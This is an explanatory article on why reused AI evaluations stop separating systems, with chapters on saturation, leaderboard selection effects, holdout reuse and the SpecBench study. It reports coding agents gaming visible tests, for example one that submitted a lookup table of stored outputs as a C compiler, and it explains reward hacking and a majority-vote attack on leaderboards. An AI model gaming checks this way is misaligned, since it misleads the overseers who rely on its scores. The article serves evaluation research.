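# Why reused AI evaluations stop telling systems apart, and how held-out, fresh and altered cases keep them informative

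## What does it mean for a test to tell systems apart?

An AI evaluation is a set of cases and a rule for marking an AI system's responses to them. A case may be a school arithmetic problem, a bug in a program, or a request that the system should refuse. The score is usually the share of cases passed. A benchmark is an evaluation that many developers run and report, and a leaderboard is a ranking based on a benchmark. Developers use evaluations to decide which version of a system to release, customers use them to choose between products, and safety teams use them to check whether a known fault is gone.

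A developer who reports that a model solves 480 of 500 mathematics problems means to make a claim about mathematics problems in general, not just those 500. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that the questions are a random draw from a far larger, unseen population. The true score is the model's average over that whole population, and the observed score, on the cases that were run, is an estimate of it.

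The random draw is an idealisation. People who build benchmarks take problems from the competitions, textbooks and code repositories they can reach, so it is often unclear which population a test represents, and therefore what the true score is. The idealisation is still useful for calculating how far luck alone can move a score.

### Training, validation and held-out cases

Machine-learning practice divides cases by what developers do with them. They fit the system's internal parameters to the training set. They consult the validation set during development, to choose between versions that differ in their settings or in how long training ran. They keep the held-out set away from both activities, so that the system cannot have been adapted to it. (Usage varies, and some authors swap the words "validation" and "test".)

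The division exists because of overfitting. A system overfits when it matches its examples so closely that it learns their accidental features along with the general pattern, and then does worse on other examples. In the extreme case, a model with enough parameters stores the answer to every training example and learns nothing that helps with new ones. Developers can also overfit a validation set without training on it, because when they choose the highest-scoring of many versions, its score is partly due to luck.

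### How far luck can move a score

Even without adaptation, when two systems take a test that neither has had any contact with, their observed scores will differ from their true scores, because another draw of cases would have been a little easier or harder for them. The usual measure of this difference is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the score over many repeated draws. If each case is marked pass or fail, the standard error for a pass rate p on n independent cases is √(p(1 − p)/n).

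If one system scores 80% and another 84%, each on 500 cases, their standard errors are 1.8 and 1.6 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 2.4 points, so the 4-point gap is about 1.65 standard errors. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant only if it reaches 1.96 standard errors, a threshold that two equal systems would cross by luck one time in twenty. The test has therefore not separated these two systems. With the same percentages on 2,000 cases, four times as many, the standard error of the difference halves to 1.2 points and the gap is about 3.3 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to luck.

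Many well-known tests are small by this measure. HumanEval has 164 Python programming problems, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a model's score at about 4 points when the model passes half of them. Miller calculated that, on plausible assumptions, a test needs about 970 independent questions to detect a true difference of 3 points four times out of five at the usual significance level.

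The simple formula for the standard error assumes that questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions at once. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error was three times as large as the simple formula gives. Some of the noise also comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently on a second run. Averaging several answers per question reduces that noise, but not the noise from which questions the test happens to contain.

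The calculation with 80% and 84% treated the two scores as if they came from separate sets of cases. Normally both systems take the same cases, and then only the cases that one passes and the other fails carry information about the difference between them. On 500 shared cases, the two scores are 400 and 420 passes. Let b be the number of cases that only the better system passes and c the number that only the other one passes, so that b − c = 20. The gap in standard errors is roughly (b − c)/√(b + c). If the two systems succeed and fail independently of each other, they disagree on about 148 cases and the gap is 1.64 standard errors, about the same as before. If they disagree on only 60 cases, split 40 to 20, the same gap of 20 cases is 2.6 standard errors, which is stronger evidence of a difference. Strong systems tend to have trouble with the same cases, which is why Miller recommends this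 paired comparison wherever case-by-case results exist.

### Which cases do the separating

Discrimination is a test's power to give reliably different results to systems that differ in the ability being tested. In the paired formula, it comes from the cases that one system passes and the other fails, because a case that both pass or both fail adds nothing to b or c.

More generally, if k of m systems pass a case, the case separates k(m − k) pairs, each made up of one system that passes and one that fails. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, applied this count to twelve language models and 406 questions on Indian financial regulation. Twelve models make 66 pairs. A question that six models get right separates 36 of them, one that eleven get right separates 11, and one that all or none get right separates none. Of the 406 questions, 143 were answered correctly by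 all twelve models and 5 by none, so more than a third of the test did not affect the models' ranking. The 134 questions that between four and nine models answered correctly accounted for 69% of all separations.

How many cases separate systems depends on which systems one compares. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined the public results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software faults to repair. Across all 134 entries, from weak to strong, 94% of the tasks separated at least one pair. Among the ten best entries, only 164 tasks (33%) did, since all ten solved 285 and all ten failed 51. A paired statistical test could not separate any of the 29 pairs of neighbouring entries in the top thirty.

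Removing the dead cases spreads out the scores but doesn't help separate the systems. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on only the 209 tasks that still divided the top twenty, the spread of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but the number of neighbouring pairs the test could separate stayed at zero. The paired test already ignored the dead cases, so removing them added no evidence. Separating systems requires new cases on which they disagree, with one system doing better on most of them. On a larger split of the same benchmark, with 2,294 tasks and entries scoring from 0.2% to 52.6%, the same test separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs.

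A case that every system passes cannot help rank them, but it still counts towards the estimate of each system's true score. A team checking whether an old fault has returned may also want a case that every sound version passes.

### Sixty benchmarks

Researchers call a test saturated when the best systems score near its ceiling and it can no longer tell them apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) made the broadest attempt to measure how common saturation is. They collected benchmarks from widely cited papers and from 61 model reports that large developers published between 2022 and 2025, kept the text-only ones with usable leaderboards, and added some to fill gaps, for a total of 60. For each benchmark, they recorded the five best scores and properties such as age, size, language, and whether the test data were public.

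Their definition requires the top systems to be statistically alike and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark is stagnant. The leading systems have similar, middling scores, and a better generation of systems may spread the scores out again.

The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index equals 1 when the five leaders tie exactly, 0.37 when the gap is one standard error, and 0.02 when it is two. Akhtar and colleagues label an index of 0.7 or more "high" saturation and 0.9 or more "very high". Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had at least high saturation, and 14 of those had very high saturation.

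The study calculates the standard error using the square root of the number of cases, n, instead of n itself, so 500 cases count as about 22. Benchmarks in the sample range from a few dozen cases to several hundred thousand, and the study's stated reason for the square root is that plain n would give the largest ones such small errors that they would hardly ever look saturated. The resulting error bars are much wider than sampling error. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the five leading systems scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The study's method gives a standard error of 3.4 points for that one-point gap and an index of 0.92, whereas the ordinary formula would give 0.7 points and an index of 0.14.

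The table gives the five cases that Akhtar and colleagues worked through. The last column is a recalculation with the full number of cases.

| Benchmark | Cases | Top-five gap (points) | Index | Gap in the study's standard errors | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed questions, regularly renewed) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
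| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 1.2 | 8.7 |

LiveBench and MATH-500 fail to separate first from fifth by either calculation. The first and fifth systems on LiveCodeBench are almost three ordinary standard errors apart, yet the study classes it as "highly saturated". Using plain n would not have made a good index either. If five systems had identical true scores and each was tested on its own random sample of cases, the gap between best and worst would average about 1.6 standard errors, and exp(−R²) would be about 0.07 even though the systems were perfectly tied.

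So the labels are less reliable than the ranking. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced the square root of n with plain n, the ranking of the 60 benchmarks from least to most saturated barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them kept the same label. There is solid evidence that top scores are far more compressed on some benchmarks than on others, but the finding that "nearly half" are saturated depends on the chosen exponent.

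The index also leaves out the second half of the definition. Because a benchmark's true ceiling is rarely known, the study uses the best observed score instead, which automatically puts every benchmark's leader at the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index in the table although its leaders score about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation. The count of 29 therefore includes both tests that systems have nearly finished and tests on which they are stuck at similar scores below the true ceiling.

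Age and test size were the steadiest predictors of a high index when the study fitted all the recorded properties at once. The raw age trend was weak and not statistically significant. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. Akhtar and colleagues interpret the trend as a sign of repeated optimisation against a fixed target, but acknowledge that they cannot establish the cause from their data. Systems in general have also improved, so older tests have had longer to become easy.

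Larger tests had lower indices, partly because of how the index is calculated. A larger test has a smaller standard error, so the same gap in scores gives a higher R and a lower index. Using more cases is still good advice, for the reasons in the worked example above.

The strongest conclusion rests on the least data. The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private test data, and its authors warn benchmark builders not to count on secrecy. But 56 of the benchmarks were public and only 4 were private. If two of the four private benchmarks were saturated, the 95% interval for the underlying rate would run from about 7% to 93%, so secrecy could help a great deal or even do harm. There is also no reason to expect secrecy to keep scores apart when systems have actually learnt to do the task.

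Most of the other comparisons either showed no difference or were confounded by age. Multiple-choice and free-answer benchmarks saturated similarly. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also sixteen months younger on average. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, but this is only suggestive because authorship type and age were closely linked in the sample.

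### Why a score can be high and flat

An index of this kind shows that the top systems' scores have become close, but not why. The most favorable explanation is that the systems can do the task, in which case the test has served its purpose.

Another is that the test itself is faulty. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, every perfect system scores 95%. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined samples of fifteen older benchmarks, most of which the field regarded as finished, and had people inspect every question that at least one leading model got wrong. On most of the fifteen, more than half of the apparent failures were due to a faulty question or key. In GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the share of bad questions was larger than leading models' reported error rate. Yet real failures remained after the cleaning, which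 people had missed because they assumed that the last few per cent were all noise. On most of the tasks, no model of January 2025 got everything right. Several models, when asked which of two events came second, named the first more than 85% of the time.

When a test has too few cases, sampling error alone can hide differences between systems. The remaining two causes are adaptation, where developers chose or changed their systems based on results on these same cases, and contamination, where the training data included the cases, their answers or close equivalents. Several causes can affect one benchmark, and the old scores aren't enough to distinguish them. New cases of the same kind and difficulty can partly separate them, because the expected results differ by cause.

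| Cause of the flat, high score | What it predicts on new cases |
|---|---|
| Real mastery | Scores stay high and close together; only harder cases separate the systems |
| Faulty cases | The same plateau if the new cases come from the same unchecked process; with checked cases, scores rise and the failures that remain are real |
| Too few cases | The general level holds, but the order of the systems changes from one small set to the next; a large enough set brings out any real gap |
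| Adaptation to the test | Scores fall, and fall furthest for the systems that developers tuned most closely to the old cases |
| Contamination | Scores fall, and fall furthest for the systems that had the old cases in their training data |

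## Why do scores on a reused test stop meaning what they did?

Developers can adapt a system to a test without training on it, either by keeping the highest-scoring of many versions or by fixing the cases a version failed. Both are ordinary engineering, but both can create an adaptivity gap, the amount by which adapting to the particular cases raises the observed score above the true score. When developers keep the highest-scoring version, the gap comes from sampling error, so it shrinks as the test grows. Fixing failed cases does not depend on luck, and the resulting gap can be as large on a long test as on a short one.

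### Keeping the best of many versions

Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a system on 200 cases, and each version has a true score of 70%. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 points, so some versions will score near 67% and others near 73%. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring version will score about 70 + 1.87 × 3.2 = 76%, although all 20 are equally good. If the team reruns that version on 200 new cases, it should expect 70%.

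The inflation grows slowly as the number of versions increases and shrinks as the test gets larger. The best of 100 versions would score about 78% on the same 200 cases, while the best of 20 would score about 72% on 2,000 cases.

These figures assume that each version's luck is independent of the others'. Versions of one system usually resemble each other, so they pass and fail mostly the same cases, and an easy draw of cases raises all their scores. Picking the best scorer inflates the result only through luck that the versions don't share. Two independent versions at 70% would disagree on about 84 of the 200 cases. If each pair disagrees on only 21, the expected inflation halves to about 3 points.

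Versions normally differ in true score too, so the winner is partly better and partly lucky. If true scores average 70% with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, the same as the noise, the top scorer of 20 versions will get about 79% on the test but have a true score of about 74%. The team was right to choose that version, but reporting 79% would overstate its true score by about 5 points.

The inflated score does harm when someone compares it with another system's. In the earlier example of 20 equal versions, suppose a rival company tested a single version with a true score of 73%. The rival's system is better than any of the 20, but it will rank lower about four times in five.

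### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks language models. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. LMArena (now called Arena), the organisation behind it, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses. A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to beat it about 64% of the time.

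In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on two million of these contests. They found that LMArena let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model at once, under anonymous labels, and publish only the one they preferred. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was preparing to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found no private variants from academic laboratories. According to the conference version of the paper, Meta then made one model public, in second place.

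To see what a company could gain this way, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing more variants, but a summary in their paper gives about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

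LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, and estimated that testing 50 variants inflated a score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the simulated gain depended entirely on the spread assumed between variants, and that the simulation did not separate picking a better model, which a leaderboard ought to help with, from picking a lucky score.

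LMArena is closer to right about how much luck can raise a score. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents of known strength, the standard error of a score is about 6 points. The best of 27 identical variants scores on average two standard errors too high, or about 13 points. The intervals around the identical copies were wider, roughly 21 points either way, which would make the expected inflation for 27 variants about 21 points. Neither figure is near 100. But the top of the table is so crowded that these amounts matter. Two copies of the same model scored 17 points apart by chance alone, with four other models between them. The noise was within the confidence intervals, but that doesn't answer Singh and colleagues, because a company that publishes only its best result benefits from that noise.

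It may also be unclear what a higher-scoring variant is better at. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta had customised the Llama 4 version on its leaderboard for human preference and should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena added the downloadable version as a separate entry, since customers could learn little about the model they could use from the score of a special version.

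The Arena has one advantage over a fixed benchmark, because visitors keep sending new requests. Votes cast after a model's release therefore dilute any luck it had in private testing. LMArena promised to mark some scores as provisional until enough new votes arrived. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) extends this to every model that its developer tested privately, but still allows several private variants. If the team reruns the winner on a fixed set of 200 cases, the luck stays in the score, because the model will pass largely the same cases and score 76% again.

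### Learning the answers from the scores

In the example with 20 versions, the team built all of them before it saw any score. More often, developers look at a score, change the system and look again. Each look at a score is a query, and a choice is adaptive if it depends on earlier results on the same test set. Adaptive choices can inflate a score much faster than picking the best of several finished versions does, because many scores together reveal something about the individual answers.

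Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrated this in *The Ladder* with an attack on machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit a list of answers and receive a score but never see the answer key. A slightly stronger variant of the attack is easy to work out by hand.

Suppose a test has n yes/no questions, half with the answer yes and half no. Without reading the questions, an attacker submits k lists of random answers and notes the score of each. Where a list scores below half, they reverse every answer in it, which turns a score of 49% into 51%. They then choose the final answer to each question by majority vote among the resulting lists.

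A random list gets half of n questions right on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). Reversing the lists that score below half puts every list at or above half. A normal variable is on average about 0.8 standard deviations from its mean, so the average list now scores about 1/2 + 0.4/√n. On 10,000 questions that is 50.4%, a gain that looks negligible.

On any one question, each of the k lists is right with probability 1/2 + 0.4/√n, so the expected number of right votes exceeds k/2 by 0.4k/√n. The standard deviation of that number is about √k/2, so its expected value is 0.8√(k/n) standard deviations above k/2. The majority is therefore right with probability Φ(0.8√(k/n)), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. The same holds for every question on the test, so this is also the majority's expected score.

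The table compares the result with simply keeping the best of the 500 random lists.

| Questions | Best single list of 500 | Majority vote of 500 lists | True score of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 51.5% | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 54.8% | 71% | 50% |

The true score stays at 50% because the lists contain no knowledge of the subject. On a question outside the test, each list's answer is a coin toss, whether or not it was reversed, so the majority answer is also a coin toss. The lists' tiny advantages exist only on the questions used to score them.

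The number of queries also matters far more for the majority vote than for the best single list. On 10,000 questions, increasing the number of lists from 500 to 2,000 raises the best single list's score from 51.5% to 51.7% and the majority vote's from 57% to 64%.

Blum and Hardt's version discards the lists that score worse than half and keeps the others as they are. That leaves about k/2 lists with the same average advantage, so the factor of 0.8 in the formula falls to about 0.56. The growth with √(k/n) is the same, and matches the theorem they proved for their attack. They tried the attack in a simulated competition with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The public score climbed well above chance, while the score on the other 8,000 answers stayed close to half. Rounding the scores is a weak defence, because the attack still works if the rounding error is no larger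 than about 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 answers. They designed the Ladder, the scoring rule in the paper's title, to resist the attack.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows that the worst-case inflation of scores from reusing a test is largest for yes/no questions and smaller when each question has many possible answers.

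Honest developers can follow the same steps without submitting random answers. A team tries several hundred small changes to its instructions, filters and settings, keeps each one that raises the score by a fraction of a point, and merges those into the next release. If most of the changes did nothing for the true score, the team has added up many small lucky gains on the same cases. The formula shows what is possible, not what a typical team will get, because real changes are not random guesses and teams rarely combine them so efficiently.

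### Repairing the failures on the list

Developers who can see which cases failed can raise the score more directly. Suppose a system has a true score of 90% and fails 50 of 500 cases. The developers add a rule for each of the 50 that catches that input and no other. The observed score rises to 100%, while the true score is still 90%. With 5,000 cases they would have to write ten times as many rules, but if they did, the gap between the observed and true scores would again be 10 points.

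Most repairs fix more than the case that failed. A developer who understands why it failed can often remove the cause, so that similar cases outside the test also pass. But a repair that fixes only the tested case produces the same pass, so the score can't show which kind of repair was made.

Suppose sound versions pass a check with probability 0.95 and faulty versions with probability 0.30, and that before the check a version is as likely to be sound as faulty. Of 100 sound and 100 faulty versions, we would expect 95 sound and 30 faulty ones to pass, so a version that passes is sound with probability 95/125, or 76%. If developers then tune the faulty versions to pass just as often as the sound ones, without removing the fault, we would expect 95 of each to pass. A version that passes is then sound with probability 50%, the same as before the check.

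The ratio of the two pass rates, here 0.95/0.30 or about 3.2, is the likelihood ratio, which measures how far a pass shifts the odds. Passing three independent checks with a ratio of 3.2 would raise a 50% probability to 97%. Passing three with a ratio of 1 would leave it at 50%, so adding more cases of a kind that developers have already tuned for does not help.

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Singh and colleagues quote the better-known version, Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The regularity in the example is that faulty versions usually fail the check, and it held only while nobody was trying to make them pass.

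Software engineers have long distinguished between testing a program to find faults and testing it to estimate its reliability. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) calls these debug testing and operational testing. In debug testing, people choose the inputs most likely to cause trouble and repair what goes wrong. In operational testing, they draw inputs at random, in the proportions that users will send them. Debug testing may improve a program faster, but Frankl and colleagues point out that it gives no defensible estimate of the resulting reliability. Debug testing may also miss a fault that users meet every day while finding many that they would almost never meet.

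Language models that repair code show the same pattern. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model revised 220 attempted software repairs that had failed a set of automatically generated tests. The model could see those tests while revising. The revised code passed them in 22 cases, but in 14 of those it failed the benchmark's hidden tests. When the model could not see the generated tests and learned only whether its code had passed, its repairs passed those tests less often, but they also passed the hidden tests slightly less often.

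Some of those 14 repairs may have been correct. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal (2026) had two language models look for hidden tests that depend on details missing from the task description. The models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. When Aggarwal relaxed the tests on the flagged tasks, 61% of the 2,186 repairs that had previously failed passed. A gap between results on visible and hidden tests is evidence of adaptation only if a correct solution would pass both.

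### Why test suites wear out, and why teams keep them

In *Software Testing Techniques*, Beizer (1990) wrote that every method of finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs" that the method cannot find. He called this the pesticide paradox, because a farmer who sprays the same pesticide every year kills the insects it works on and is left with the others. If a program has 100 faults and a test suite can reveal 60 of them, repairing those 60 makes the program much better and lets it pass every test, but the suite cannot help find the remaining 40.

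Beizer concluded that test suites wear out because programmers learn from the bugs they hear about as well as fixing them. They change their habits and make fewer mistakes of the kinds they know about, so new code also contains mostly bugs that the old tests miss. This happens faster when feedback is better, so an effective suite in a responsive team wears out soonest. Beizer argued from experience and offered no measurements, but fixing the bugs would be enough on its own to wear out a suite.

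Teams nonetheless keep their old tests, because old faults come back. A later change can undo an earlier repair, or someone may make the same mistake elsewhere. Teams therefore rerun a regression suite, a set of cases made from past failures, to check that those failures have not returned. Meyer's *Seven Principles of Software Testing* (2008) recommends turning every failure into a permanent test case for this reason. It also says that even ten million passed tests reveal little about a program's quality.

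The same case can be useless for one purpose and good for another because its likelihood ratio can differ between them. Suppose an old fault returns in 5% of releases, and its test case fails 90% of the time when the fault is back and 1% of the time otherwise. A failure then raises the probability that the fault has returned from 5% to 83%, while a pass lowers it to about 0.5%. The ratio is still high because the developers made their latest changes for other reasons, and nobody has been tuning relapsed versions to pass.

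A regression suite gives only narrow protection. If developers fixed the original fault with a special rule for one input, that case will keep passing while the fault still affects every similar input. The protection also weakens if developers rerun the suite in each round of work and adjust the system until everything passes, because they are then tuning for the suite again. A team should want a perfect result on a regression suite before a release, including on a safety suite built from past misbehaviour, but that result is a poor estimate of the system's true score.

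### The same program under visible and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a program can satisfy the tests its developer works with and still fall short of what was asked. The developers were coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise code on their own. The benchmark has 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000).

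For each task, the agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, which it can run as often as its step budget allows. Each visible test checks one feature, while the held-out tests, which the agent never sees, combine the same features. For a database, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, and a held-out test may require all three in one request. The researchers confirmed that both sets can be passed by writing a reference program for each task that does so. Their measure is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

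Almost all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, so it took the held-out tests to separate them clearly. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out scores, but none had a gap of zero. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, had average gaps of about 43 to 48 points under three strategies for choosing which draft to develop further. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with reference programs of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines. But program size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in gaps, so some short tasks produced wide gaps for their size and some long ones did not.

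The most extreme example came from a task to write a compiler for the C programming language. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a table of 2,900 lines, and submitted a "compiler" that looks up its input in the table and returns the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure discarded it because it kept only the draft with the best visible score.

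Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often the agent had built each feature separately, so the features worked alone but failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests, because the part that grouped rows could not use columns from a joined table. That task has only 11 held-out tests, so the 35% is rough, but sampling error can't explain a gap of 65 points.

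The held-out tests are harder than the visible ones, and an honest programmer with a half-finished database would also pass the simple tests and fail the combined ones. If three features each work in combination nine times in ten, only 73% of requests that use all three succeed, even with no adaptation to any test. So Zhao and colleagues use too broad a label when they call the whole gap between the two scores reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what it is supposed to measure.

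One of their experiments helps separate the explanations. They added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the held-out set unchanged. On the database task, the average gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could make the features work together but had had no reason to. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed, which suggests that the combinations were hard to build.

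An earlier study by the same team, included with *SpecBench*, has a cleaner comparison. Agents wrote programs for ten optimisation problems, such as scheduling and packing. They saw their score on a small set of instances, and the researchers then scored the programs on the full hidden set. In 46.8% of the optimisations, the visible score improved and the hidden score did not. On a second set of tasks, where agents sped up small programs for graphics processors, the gap between the visible and hidden success rates grew from 26 points after 10 steps to 58 after 100. But the hidden measure there was the speed of training a whole AI model, which may not change noticeably when one component gets faster. The widening gap is consistent with repeated selection on a visible score, but the figures probably overstate how much of the visible gain was false.

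The gap can also appear when people supervise the agent. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human supervision, and the project used a well-known public collection of more than 900 C programs as its test suite. The compiler passed all of them. On SpecBench, which played no part in its development, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the 299 held-out tests, even though 150 of the held-out tests came from that same public collection. Nearly all of its roughly 50 held-out failures were among 61 tests that contain invalid programs, which a compiler should reject. For example, it accepted a program that declares a decimal number and sets it to the word "hello". The public collection checks only that valid programs run correctly, so the project never had a failure of this kind to fix.

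## How many times can a test set be consulted?

Every score that developers see reveals a little about the cases in the test set, and the majority-vote attack shows how large the total can become. A test set's query budget is how many queries its owner can answer, or how much information the owner can release, before the set's scores may be wrong by more than a stated amount. The budget depends on the set's size, but even more on what the owner reveals in reply to each query.

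### Versions fixed in advance

The simplest case is a team that finishes all k versions of a system before it sees any score. For a single version, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a misleading test set. If the n cases are independent draws, then

Pr(|observed score − true score| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

This holds for any true score, so it is somewhat more cautious than a calculation from the standard error. For k versions, we add up the k probabilities, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. (Statisticians call this the union bound.) The probability that any of the k scores is wrong by more than ε is therefore at most 2k exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for ε gives

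ε = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)).

With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the error is at most 4.3 points for one version, 7.3 points for a thousand and 9.4 points for a million. This bound depends on the number of versions only through its logarithm, so a team that fixes its versions in advance will rarely have too many to score on one test set.

### What changes when queries are adaptive

The formula fails as soon as developers use earlier scores to build the next version. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that a version fixed in advance would score much too high on only a few of the test sets that might have been drawn. But a version built using earlier scores depends on which test set was drawn, because a different set would have produced different scores and led the developers to build a different version. The version they build may therefore be one that scores too high on the set they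 have.

In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, Zheng (2015) ran the majority-vote attack on 1,000 yes/no questions. Within 1,000 submissions, the score climbed from 50% to about 80%, although the answers were still guesses. If the 1,000 lists of answers had been written in advance, the error would have been at most 7.3 points according to the formula.

The budget against this attack is also small when the owner publishes every score. The last section's formula, Φ(0.8√(k/n)), implies that an attacker needs about 25 queries to gain 5 points on 1,000 questions, and about 250 queries on 10,000. This budget grows only in proportion to the number of questions, whereas the budget for versions fixed in advance grows exponentially.

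The textbook remedy is to collect a new test set for every query. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), the paper that opened this line of theory, points out that the amount of data then grows in proportion to the number of queries. Even short projects need a lot of it. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) calculates the amount for a team that wants the scores of ten versions to be accurate to within 1 point at 99% confidence. One set of 38,000 cases is enough if the team fixes the versions in advance, but collecting a new set of that size for each version brings the total to 380,000.

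### Counting the bits

A test set stays reliable over more uses if its owner limits how much each query reveals. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows this with what computer scientists call a description-length argument.

Suppose that all the replies to a team's queries add up to b bits, the equivalent of b yes/no answers. The team can then receive at most 2^b different sequences of replies. If it has a rule for turning replies into the next version, it can end up with at most 2^b different final versions. Someone who knew the rule could list them all before anyone drew the test set, so the union bound applies to that list. Replacing k with 2^b gives

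ε = √((b ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/(2n)),

which grows roughly with √(b/n). Nobody needs to know the team's rule, and it may involve chance. The argument only requires that the replies are the team's sole source of information about the test set.

On 1,000 cases, 10 bits of feedback allow an error of up to 7.3 points, the same as for a thousand fixed versions, because 10 bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. With 100 bits, the error can reach 19 points. An exact score on 1,000 cases takes one of 1,001 values, or about 10 bits, so ten exact scores may reveal 100 bits.

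Hubis and colleagues built a tool on this principle. It lets developers study a validation set freely but hides the test set. For each version, it shows one of five signals, each standing for a range of differences between the validation and test scores. The next version may depend on all the earlier signals, so the number of possible versions multiplies by five at each step. A stricter setting shows only the worst signal so far. Because that signal can only stay the same or get worse, far fewer sequences of signals are possible.

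| What developers learn from the hidden cases | Possible versions to cover | Cases needed for ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| The results of each version on its own new test set | 10 | 380,000 |
| One of five signals for each version | 12 million | 108,000 |
| Only the worst signal so far | 3,002 | 66,000 |
| Nothing until all ten versions are finished | 10 | 38,000 |

The bound overestimates the damage but is about right on how it grows. For k = 500 exact scores on n = 10,000 questions, it allows an error of 48 points, while the majority-vote attack gains 7. Both figures grow with √(k/n), apart from a logarithmic factor, so no better proof could show that publishing every score is safe.

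### Adding noise, and the limit at n²

The owner can also add random noise to each score. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes/no questions and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The score of a random list of answers has a standard deviation of only half a point, so the noise mostly hides whether a list did better or worse than chance. If an attacker reverses the lists that seem to score below 50%, the lists then average about 0.1 points above 50%, instead of 0.4 without noise. The attacker therefore needs 8,500 lists instead of 500 to reach 57%.

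In general, noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the number of lists the attacker needs by 1 + 4nσ². If σ stays the same while the test grows, that number grows with n² instead of n. But the noise also typically throws honest developers' scores off by another 2 points.

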